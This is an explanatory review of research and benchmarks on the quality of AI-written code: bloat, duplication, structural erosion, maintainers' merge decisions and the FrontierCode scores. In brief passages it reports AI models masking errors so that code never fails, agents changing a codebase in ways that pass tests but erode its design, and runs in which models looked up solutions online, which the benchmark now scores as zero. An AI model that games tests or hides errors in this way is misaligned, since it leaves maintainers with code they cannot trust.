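Sonar sells SonarQube, a static analyser, and tests language models by running it on their answers to more than 4,400 Java tasks. Its first results appeared in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025). The table adds figures from Sarkar's *New data on code quality* and *Claude Opus 4.7*, Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, and Sonar's later results for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

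| Model | Lines of Java | Lines per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 209,994 | 47 | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 High | 974,379 | 219 | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 702,720 | 158 | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 750,198 | 169 | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 617,132 | 139 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 370,816 | 83 | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 639,465 | 144 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 566,389 | 127 | 82.6% |
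| Claude Opus 4.7 | 336,283 | 76 | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 391,456 | 88 | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 916,813 | 206 | 88.6% |

These differences are too large to be chance. In *OpenAI GPT-5.5*, Sarkar ran that model on the tasks ten times and reported 703,324 lines, within 0.1% of the later count in the table. However, the amount of reasoning a model does before answering may affect the line count. Sonar set GPT-5.2 to high reasoning effort and the later OpenAI models to medium, so the drop after GPT-5.2 may not mean that OpenAI's models became more concise.

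GPT-5.5 wrote more than three times as much code as GPT-4o, but its functions were shorter on average. GPT-4o averaged 5.5 functions per task and 8.6 lines per function, while GPT-5.5 averaged 20.7 functions per task and 7.6 lines per function. Comparing only function length would therefore make GPT-5.5 look more concise. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote slightly fewer and longer functions than GPT-5.5, averaging 18.5 per task and 9.1 lines each.

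Some of the extra code may be useful. Opus 5 passed more tests than any other model in the table, and a program that handles more cases needs more lines. But Opus 4.7 passed almost exactly as many tests as Opus 4.6 with 40% less code, so ability alone doesn't determine how much code a model writes. Sonar's line counts appear to exclude comments, so fewer comments wouldn't explain the drop.

Sarkar warns that Opus 4.7's code is denser, with a cognitive complexity of 171 per thousand lines against 132 for Opus 4.6. Each line may take more effort to read, but the code has so many fewer lines that total complexity fell by about 23%. Opus 5's complexity per thousand lines was lower than Opus 4.8's (132 against 146), but its total was more than twice as high. The total matters more to anyone who has to review the whole program.

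The claim that Opus 4.7 does the same work in less code is only partly tested, however. Sonar counts lines on all the tasks but runs tests only on the 544 from HumanEval and a similar set, MBPP. The other 3,900 or so come from the ComplexCodeEval benchmark, and Sonar doesn't check whether those answers work. Opus 4.7 may have written more concise code for them, or it may have left out code the tasks required.

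Dead code has become rarer even as programs have grown. Sonar's 2025 figures imply about 6.2 cases of dead, unused or redundant code per thousand lines from GPT-4o. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar found 1.4 from GPT-5.5 and 0.9 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Comments are scarce in OpenAI's recent models, at 1.5% of Sol's output and 0.9% of Terra's, so redundant comments can't account for much of the programs' length. More likely causes are needless error handling, abstractions used in only one place and unrequested features, along with code that the tasks needed. An analyser has trouble identifying these because it has no access to the programmer's request. It could report an unused variable in the shop's function, but not that the `decimals` option was unwanted.

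### Duplication and error masking in real projects

Sonar's tasks start from an empty file, so they can't show whether a model repeats code that a project already has. GitClear, which sells software for analysing programmers' work, studies changes to real projects. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports on a study in which GitClear and GitKraken, a maker of tools for managing code, analysed 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026.

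A study by Bill Harding, chief executive of GitClear, found that code duplication was 81% higher than before AI tools spread. It counted a block as duplicated if it repeated at least five meaningful lines in a row. Over the same period, the rate at which programmers moved existing code, usually to reuse it elsewhere, fell by 70%. New code also contained 35% fewer calls to other functions. Harding said that "every time you want something, AI creates a new package for it". A team may eventually have five slightly different implementations of the same thing.

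Error masking rose by 47%. GitClear's measure covers code that catches errors, methods that are only stubs, and safe-navigation operators, which return an empty value when an object is missing instead of failing. The `except TypeError` in the shop's function is a small example. According to Harding, working out which inputs a function will receive takes time and tokens, so a model takes the shortcut of writing code that never fails. Maintainers then have to work out which error handling somebody added for a reason. The measure includes deliberate error handling too, so some of the increase may be sensible precautions.

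It is hard to say how much of this comes from AI, because the study compares periods, not programmers with and without AI. It identified only a quarter of commits (saved sets of changes) as AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size and duplication had not changed in the other three quarters, the AI-assisted ones would need more than four times the old rate of duplication to raise the total by 81%. That is possible, particularly if agents make larger commits or if many AI-assisted commits went unrecognised. But programmers' own habits may also have changed, perhaps because deadlines are tighter now that people expect code to be written faster.

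GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* summarises an earlier study of 211 million lines, in which duplicated code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025, while moved code fell from 25% to under 10%. Harding says duplication grew more slowly in the latest data, so the worst of the increase may be over.

GitClear and Sonar sell tools for detecting problems in code, so they have a commercial reason to find them. Sonar's reports regularly end by recommending more code analysis. A line count is hard to slant, but a company can choose which measures to put in the headline, and "error masking" is a less neutral name than "error handling".

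GitClear's finding and Merz's view that agents are too keen to avoid repetition could both be true, though they seem to conflict. An agent can easily spot two similar passages in the code it is writing and move them into a helper, but it can reuse a function from elsewhere in the project only if it has found and read it. New code would then be full of small helpers, some of which do the same thing as older functions.

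## Factoring and decay under repeated change

Factoring is how a programmer divides a program into functions and modules, including whether each piece of logic is kept in one place. Its quality shows when somebody changes the program. Two programs can pass the same tests and have the same length, yet a new requirement may take three lines in one and a rewrite of the other. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas advised programmers to work out which decisions are likely to change and hide each one in its own module.

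Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, gave coding agents a task that shows the difference. The agents had to build a command-line tool that searches source code, in five steps:

1. Search Python files for exact text or text patterns.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files as well.
3. Match code by its structure, with placeholders such as `$X` that stand for any piece of code.
4. Select code by more complicated rules and fix it automatically.
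5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

The agent sees each step only when it gets there. Suppose that at step 1 it writes `if path.endswith(".py")` wherever it opens a file and `"python"` wherever it prints a result. That works. At step 2 it has to find all those places and add branches for nine more file extensions. At step 3 each branch needs its own way of parsing a language, and step 5 adds three more languages. The agent could instead have started with a table:

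```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}
```

Step 2 then adds nine entries to the table and changes little else. At step 1 the two versions have almost the same description length, so the difference appears only when the second language is added.

If a second language is never added, a table with one entry is a small piece of bloat. The agent can't know whether one will be, but the first specification gives each search rule an optional list of languages in which the only allowed value is "python". Using a list suggests that more languages are expected. A table adds only one line, so it is a sensible precaution, while a complete plug-in system for languages would be excessive at this stage.

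### Agents extending their own code

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems like this one, divided into 196 steps, or checkpoints. The agent starts with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it gets the new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out its earlier design from the code. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent can't see the tests, because internal details or tests could reveal a good design. Benchmarks built from the history of real projects don't test how agents cope with their own early design decisions, because their agents extend code written by humans.

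Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, using only Python and mostly the model developer's own agent software. The default prompt asked for a program that completely solves the specification, without asking for clean code, and added, "That is all you need to do."

They measured two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

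verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code / all lines

A line that is both duplicated and wasteful counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 duplicated lines and 30 wasteful ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30. To find wasteful lines, Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules based on established good practice, complaints on social media and verbose code they had seen. One rule flags variables that the program uses only once.

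Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f gets a mass, which depends on its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √lines(f)

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 16 and nine 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160. Each small one has a mass of 3 × 4 = 12, so the nine total 108. Erosion is 160/268, or about 0.60.

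Now suppose the agent cuts the large function in two at line 50. A complexity of 16 means 15 decision points, so the halves might have 7 and 8 of them, and complexities of 8 and 9. Neither is above 10, so erosion drops to 0. It would drop to 0 whether the cut helped the next programmer, by separating reading the input from calculating the result, or made the code worse, by creating `part_one` and `part_two` and passing a dozen variables between them.

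The threshold also makes the score sensitive to minor changes in small programs. If the large function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0. Adding one decision to the same 100 lines would raise erosion to 110/218, or 0.50.

### How the programs decayed

No model solved any problem from beginning to end. The table shows eight of the 15 models. A checkpoint passes "all tests" only if the program also passes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. "New tests" excludes the tests from earlier checkpoints, and "core tests" covers only behaviour that the specification states or shows.

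| Model | All tests | New tests | Core tests | Verbosity | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | 0.43 | 0.70 | $2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.44 | 0.75 | $3.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.48 | 0.76 | $2.17 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | 0.50 | 0.73 | $0.85 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.46 | 0.64 | $0.66 |
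| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.33 | 0.51 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.51 | 0.76 | $0.74 |

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the start and end of a problem, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. Almost all the extra verbosity came from duplication, which grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by 0.3%. Prompts that asked for cleaner code lowered the initial erosion and verbosity but mostly didn't slow their growth.

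In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a `main` function that read the command line with argparse, a module in Python's standard library. The function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its mass had grown about 18-fold. The agent had replaced argparse with its own loop, which repeated two branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. Argparse accepts both forms without extra code, and even a handwritten loop needs only one pair of branches and a list of option names.

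OpenAI's models improved on both measures from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's got slightly worse from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7. This seems to conflict with Sonar's Java tests, where Opus 4.7 wrote far less code than GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 split its Java into many very short functions, which seldom have a complexity above 10. A model can therefore write little code and still score badly on erosion, and some of GPT-5.5's advantage may come from splitting code into smaller pieces, whether or not the splits are good.

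Agents also differ in real projects. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests from five coding agents. Claude Code's code was the most deeply nested, with a median of four levels against three for the others. Its pull requests were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, which may explain the deeper nesting. No agent was best on all four measures of structure, so a fault in one agent's code may not appear in another's.

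### Are small new programs comparable with mature projects?

Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measurements on 473 open-source Python repositories. Verbosity averaged 0.19 in the repositories and 0.44 in the agents' programs, while erosion averaged 0.34 and 0.68, respectively. Only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program.

Human code decays too. The researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history. Among the repositories with enough data, erosion rose in 53% and verbosity in 68%, which is not far below the agents' 75.5% for verbosity. But erosion in the agents' programs rose by 0.026 per checkpoint, about five times the human rate per sampled commit, and verbosity rose between six and seven times as fast as in human code.

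These rates are hard to compare because the steps they are measured over aren't equivalent. An agent that adds a feature to a small program may rewrite a third of it, while the same feature would barely affect the averages of a framework with two million lines. On the other hand, months of work may separate two sampled commits in a human project.

The difference in level between agent code and human repositories is also less clear than it looks. Problems have 5.4 checkpoints on average, so at 0.026 per checkpoint, erosion rises by about 0.12 during a run. If the average is 0.68, a typical run starts at around 0.62 and ends at around 0.74. The agents' first versions were already almost twice as eroded as the average human repository. Most of the gap comes either from how agents write new programs or from small new programs scoring high whoever writes them.

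One result suggests that the age and polish of the human projects don't explain the gap. GitHub repositories with fewer than 100 stars, which are mostly hobby projects, averaged 0.21 for verbosity and 0.33 for erosion, while those with at least 10,000 stars averaged 0.19 and 0.37. But stars measure popularity, and an obscure project can still be large and old. The verbosity rules may also favour humans, because Orlanski and colleagues designed them to catch wasteful code that agents write.

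A high verbosity score can reflect a design choice rather than neglect. Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, scores 0.451, slightly above the agents' average. Its maintainers deliberately repeat code so that people can read each model's implementation in one place.

Settling the question would require programmers to build the same 36 programs from the same specifications, one checkpoint at a time, and nobody has done this. There is good evidence that agents' programs get worse as the agents extend them, but "twice as eroded as human code" is only a rough estimate.

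### Projects that adopted Cursor

Real projects allow a before-and-after comparison, although with older models. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They recognised these projects by the configuration files that Cursor uses, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had none. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much the two groups changed:

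effect = change in projects that adopted Cursor − change in similar projects

The subtraction removes trends that affect everyone. It gives the right answer only if the adopters would otherwise have developed like the projects in the comparison group, some of which probably used other AI tools.

In the first month, Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines as they would have without it, but the gain disappeared after two months. The effects on quality lasted, with 30% more SonarQube warnings and 42% higher total cognitive complexity.

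The share of duplicated code rose by 7%, which could easily be chance, whereas GitClear found a large increase across the industry. Different definitions of duplication may explain part of this gap. SonarQube usually requires ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens, so it misses short copies that GitClear counts. GitClear's data also extend into 2026, when agents were writing far more code.

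Most of the additional complexity came from there being more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for the size of each codebase, the effect on warnings vanished and the effect on complexity shrank to 9%. That 9% is the study's best evidence that Cursor made code more tangled as well as longer.

In the researchers' model, complexity slowed projects down, but not enough to explain why the burst of speed ended so soon. They estimate that complexity would have had to roughly quadruple to cancel the speedup. They think many developers became frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

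### Design faults in larger generated projects

In *Beyond Functional Correctness: Design Issues in AI IDE-Generated Large-Scale Projects*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) used Cursor to build ten complete applications from detailed descriptions, with a person guiding the work feature by feature. The applications averaged 16,965 lines and 114 files, and scored 91% for functional correctness when the researchers checked them by hand. SonarQube found 3,193 design issues, not counting 1,612 that the researchers rejected as false positives. CodeScene, another analyser, found 1,305. Duplicated code, complex code and overlong methods were among the most common issues.

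SonarQube found thousands of issues in the applications' roughly 170,000 lines of code, which comes to 19 per thousand lines, or 28 with the false positives. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) reports SonarQube counts of 11, 27 and 49 issues per thousand lines for three established open-source projects. The generated applications look fairly ordinary by this measure, though the two studies may not have used exactly the same rules. The total also depends heavily on the tool, since SonarQube and CodeScene agreed on only 133 issues.

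Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, looked for code smells, which are features that often indicate a design problem, such as an overlong method or two modules that depend on each other. They analysed solutions to contest problems and larger projects from MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer. The amount of code in a MetaGPT project predicted its architectural problems almost perfectly, partly because a bigger project has more room for problems. Programs that ran were as badly structured as programs that failed, so selecting programs that work wouldn't select better-designed ones.

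In a pattern Zhu and colleagues call the "Modular Mirage", the agents spread the code over many files, as an experienced programmer would, but the code within each file was mostly unrelated. This is the same fault as `part_one` and `part_two`, on a larger scale. The code looks tidy in a list of files, and a limit on function size wouldn't catch the problem.

### Does structure matter if machines maintain the code?

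Programmers value good structure because people can keep only a little in mind at once. If agents do all the maintenance, the objection goes, that reason disappears and a tangled program is as good as a tidy one. This argument needs three assumptions:

- Agents change tangled code as reliably as tidy code.
- Any extra cost of working with tangled code is too small to matter.
- People no longer need to understand the code.

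Trivedi and Schmitt directly tested whether an agent is more reliable on cleaner code. They made six pairs of repositories, where the two in each pair behaved the same but differed in cleanliness, as measured by SonarQube. In three pairs, an agent had degraded a clean repository by merging functions, copying logic and adding dead code. In the other three, an agent had cleaned up a messy one. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed practically the same share of hidden tests on the cleaner code (91.3%) as on the messier code (92.1%). Both researchers work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube, so they had no commercial reason to hope for this result.

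Weaker models may need cleaner code. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, asked models to refactor 5,000 Python contest solutions and ran each program's tests afterwards. They rated the original code with CodeHealth, CodeScene's 1-to-10 score, and called code healthy if it scored at least 9. Five medium-sized open models broke healthy programs 15–30% less often than unhealthy ones. The best of the five, Qwen3-Coder-30B, broke 19% of healthy programs and 28% of unhealthy ones.

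For stronger systems the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 13% of healthy programs and 16% of unhealthy ones, and Claude Code, using the same model, broke 4% and 5%. The researchers tested these two on only 1,000 programs, so they could have missed a modest effect. Claude Code broke few programs partly because its changes were cautious, often just renaming variables and tidying the layout.

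Even for the medium-sized models, structure may not be the whole explanation. Healthy code has less to fix, so there are fewer occasions for a model to make a risky change. CodeHealth was also a poor predictor of which programs would break, though better than program length or the model's own uncertainty. Some of the authors work for CodeScene, which sells the score.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence against the objection. The researchers removed the bodies of functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. If the new code passed the existing tests, the agent attempted a later bug fix or feature twice, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, on four sets of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the agent solved fewer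 tasks when it started from its own code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7.

The complexity and length of the initial code didn't explain these failures. The clearest warning sign was a difference between the human and agent versions in how they checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version carried on with an empty value. Among tasks that the agent solved from only one starting point, the odds that the human code was that starting point were 1.83 times as high when the versions differed in this way. GitClear found the same error masking in real projects, and measures such as erosion don't detect it.

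However, the comparison favours human code in two ways. The models may have memorised the original code and its later fixes. The hidden tests also come from the original projects, so an agent's version could fail only because it raises a different but equally reasonable error.

Together these studies suggest that a strong agent can make a single change to messy code about as reliably as to clean code, as long as the mess doesn't alter what the code does. There is less evidence about long series of changes. In SlopCodeBench, the share of checkpoints where the program passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, but later checkpoints may also be harder. Erosion barely predicted whether the agent would pass the next checkpoint, with a correlation of −0.02, against −0.21 for the number of lines.

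The average cost of a SlopCodeBench checkpoint grew 2.2-fold from start to end. Decay may not explain all of this rise, because the programs also grew and the agent had more to read. The cost of the next checkpoint had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of lines but only 0.17 with erosion. Bloat therefore probably raises the cost more than bad factoring does.

Trivedi and Schmitt could isolate the effect of messy code better, because each task was the same on both versions. Claude Code read 7% fewer tokens on the cleaner code and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. A 7% saving is about nine cents at the $1.29 per task that Vals AI recorded for Claude Opus 5. The saving was also unreliable, since cleaner code took fewer tokens in only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to test it, and the highest token count in ten identical runs was typically 2.5 times the lowest.

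How the code was cleaned made a big difference. In one project, the cleanup had replaced two functions, each several hundred lines long, with short functions that each called about ten clearly named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and used 35% fewer tokens. In another project, the cleanup had added helpers around a complicated function without simplifying it, and the agent used 8% more tokens. How well a function is split, which erosion doesn't measure, seems to matter to agents as well as people. Among types of task, cleaner code helped most with those that involved several modules, where it saved 11% of the tokens.

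The remaining assumption is that people won't need to understand the code. Even if they do, AI-written code may not be especially hard to understand. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled trial with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. First, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, about half with AI assistance. The other 75 then extended those solutions without AI, taking a median of 136 minutes on AI-assisted code and 173 minutes on the rest, but times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. The quality of the finished code didn't differ significantly either.

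This is reassuring about AI assistance in late 2024, when most participants used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. It is weaker evidence about code that agents have extended many times, because each solution was changed only once more. The trial could also have missed a real effect, since with 75 people in the second stage it had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

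The trial also included a few early cases of the very large code additions that agents now make routinely. Developers with AI usually added slightly less code than those without, but four of them added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One person let the AI do as much as possible and submitted 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large styling library. That solution had the second-highest CodeHealth score in the first stage, so a good structure score doesn't mean the amount of code to read is reasonable.

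People will probably have to read some of the code for as long as they are responsible for what it does. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, so a reviewer has to check the rest by reading. In the forge program, a reviewer has to compare 14 branches to find out whether all seven options work the same way. If the program used a list of names and one pair of branches, the reviewer wouldn't need to make that comparison.

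## Idiom and fit with an existing codebase

Most professional programmers add to code that other people have already written, so even a concise, well-divided function can be wrong for the project it joins. Programmers call code idiomatic if it looks like the work of someone who knows the language or the project well. Suppose the online shop's software has to print the total on an invoice, and an agent writes this (both versions are invented):

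```python
total = 0
for i in range(len(items)):
    total = total + items[i].price
line = "Total: £" + str(round(total, 2))
```

A programmer who knew both Python and the shop's code might write:

```python
total = sum(item.price for item in items)
line = _("Total: {}").format(format_price(total))
```

These versions differ in three ways, and programmers use the word "idiomatic" for all of them. Using `sum` is a convention of the language, since experienced Python programmers rarely loop through a list by index. The `_` is a convention of the project, which translates all customer-facing text with a function of that name. Calling `format_price` reuses a function the project already has. The agent instead wrote its own price formatting, which incorrectly displays a total of 19.5 as "£19.5" rather than "£19.50". A test with a total of 19.99 would miss this error.

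A model can learn the habits of Python from public code because millions of programs share them. Conventions differ between projects, so public code shows only what most projects do, which doesn't help if this one does something else. The existence of `format_price` is a fact about one codebase at one time, and if the code is private, public training data won't contain it. The agent has to learn it by searching the project or reading the team's written instructions. A model may have learned such facts about famous open-source projects in training, but they may be out of date.

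### What maintainers would merge

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, so they are the obvious people to judge whether code fits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review patches for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which the leading models now pass nearly every test. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest.

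METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Project maintainers said whether they would merge each patch. If not, they gave the main reason, which could be that the patch didn't work, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance verbose or out of line with the project's standards. METR didn't tell them which patches were AI-written.

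Maintainers don't always agree, so METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, they accepted between a third and a half of the passing patches, depending on the model. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, though pytest had only one reviewer, so its figure may reflect one person's taste. The human fixes averaged only about 17 changed lines, which leaves little room for bad style.

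Only part of the gap is due to idiom, because some rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else. The reasons for rejection also changed as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality, and Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write mergeable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch, and METR expects that better prompts would solve many of the quality problems. One condition did favour the models, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The study included no model newer than September 2025, so the gap may be quite different today.

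### Writing the maintainers' judgement down

Having maintainers review every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive, so Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked them to write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects when it came out in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets the project's testing and style guidelines and a short description of the job, and has to work out the rest from the code.

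Each task has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that the maintainer has divided into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is something that would stop the maintainer from merging the patch, such as a wrong result or a change to files that the task didn't concern. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability, which a maintainer might comment on but let through. The score of a patch is

score = 0 if it fails any blocker; otherwise, weight of the criteria it passes / weight of all criteria

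Suppose the weights add up to 20. A patch that passes every blocker but fails non-blockers with a combined weight of 5 scores 75%. Failing even one blocker reduces the score to 0. Cognition averages five attempts per task for each model, so two attempts at 75% and three at 0 give 30%. The share of patches that pass every blocker is therefore at least as high as the average score, and usually higher.

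Ordinary tests check most of the behaviour. Tests written for a specific change can be too strict for other solutions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, so FrontierCode can use a language model to adapt them to the agent's code. The agent must also write tests that fail on the original code, to show that they detect the problem.

An LLM judge grades qualities that tests can't check, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Judges can be unreliable, but giving them a maintainer's specific question about a specific patch should help. The task's author also tests the rubric by trying to write an incomplete solution that passes and a valid one that fails.

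The scope check looks for changes that the task didn't need. A maintainer can specify which files the agent may edit and limit how many lines it changes or how much the code grows. A language model can also check that an edit stays inside a particular function.

Maintainers have to set these limits carefully. If the limit for the Django username bug allowed no growth, the two-line repair would pass and the nine pasted lines would fail. The version that stores the pattern once would also fail, because it adds a line.

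### Two ways to print a warning

One task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the usual channel for error messages. It then has to use the function for every warning in the program. Some warnings are several lines long, and the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function, as in this example with invented text:

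```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function only for the first line:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may need them.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place. But Opus 4.8's version relies on the hidden assumption that `LOG_WARNING()` also writes to `std::cerr`. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file, the maintainer's version will send the whole message there, while Opus 4.8's version will send only the first line and still print the second on the screen.

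Parnas advised programmers to hide this kind of decision in one place. `LOG_WARNING()` keeps the choice of where warnings go out of the rest of the program, but Opus 4.8 put it back into every long warning. Tests of the program's current output can't distinguish the two versions, and complexity scores wouldn't either, since neither version has any branches.

The maintainer made this criterion a blocker, so a patch like Opus 4.8's scores zero even if everything else is right. That is arguably harsh, because Opus 4.8 followed the request literally. The task asked for the function wherever the program prints a message starting with "warning:", and only the first line of a long message has that prefix. In a real review, the maintainer could point out the problem in one sentence and the agent would probably fix it in a minute. A zero correctly marks the patch as not ready to merge, but it is a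 very poor measure of how much work is left.

### From 13.4% to 45.5%

Lu and colleagues reported results for all 150 tasks (Extended), the hardest 100 (Main) and the hardest 50 (Diamond). In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three sets, scoring 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%.

Cognition then released version 1.1. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it gives a zero to any run in which the model consulted an online source containing the solution. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra at 53.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 50.9% on the new Main set. Version 2.0 followed on 27 October, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place at 45.5%.

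The scores of 13.4% and 45.5%, less than five months apart, are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. The June score covers only the hardest third of the original tasks. Version 2.0 has new tasks from 55% more projects, 43% more blockers, and reference solutions that change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The table, based on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), shows how much the choice of version affects the score.

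| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

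The fairest comparison over time is probably between the two Main sets, where the best score rose from 34.3% for Opus 4.8 to 54.6% for Opus 5.5, although the rules changed between versions. These results predate the November models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

The two leading models lost about 10 points each on version 2.0, while the others lost about 20 or more. One likely reason is that version 2.0 puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that the agent should infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. An agent that repaired the Django pattern only for ASCII usernames would fail such a criterion.

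FrontierCode combines functional correctness, testing, scope and style in one number, so a model may score low because it missed a bug rather than because it ignored conventions. The models also run in different agents, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, as Epoch AI notes.

Cognition has a stake in the results because it sells a coding agent and trains its own coding model, SWE-2. It announced SWE-2 with a score of 50.0% on this benchmark. The company keeps the tasks private, which makes them harder to memorise but also prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Epoch AI's page takes its scores from Cognition, so it isn't an independent source.

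However, there is no sign in the table that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to its own benchmark. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth place among these eight models, and Cognition published the result anyway. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 5.8 points on version 1.1 to 6.2 on version 2.0. If the training had mostly taught SWE-2 the quirks of the old tasks, the lead should have shrunk on the new ones.

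### AI-written changes at one large company

Code reviews inside a company show how generated code fits a codebase that is mostly private. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.52 million changes that programmers at one large technology company submitted between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers work at Google, but the paper doesn't name the company. The company's tools recorded which characters came from AI as people worked. Across major languages, the AI-written share of code with a known origin rose from 29% to 69% during the year.

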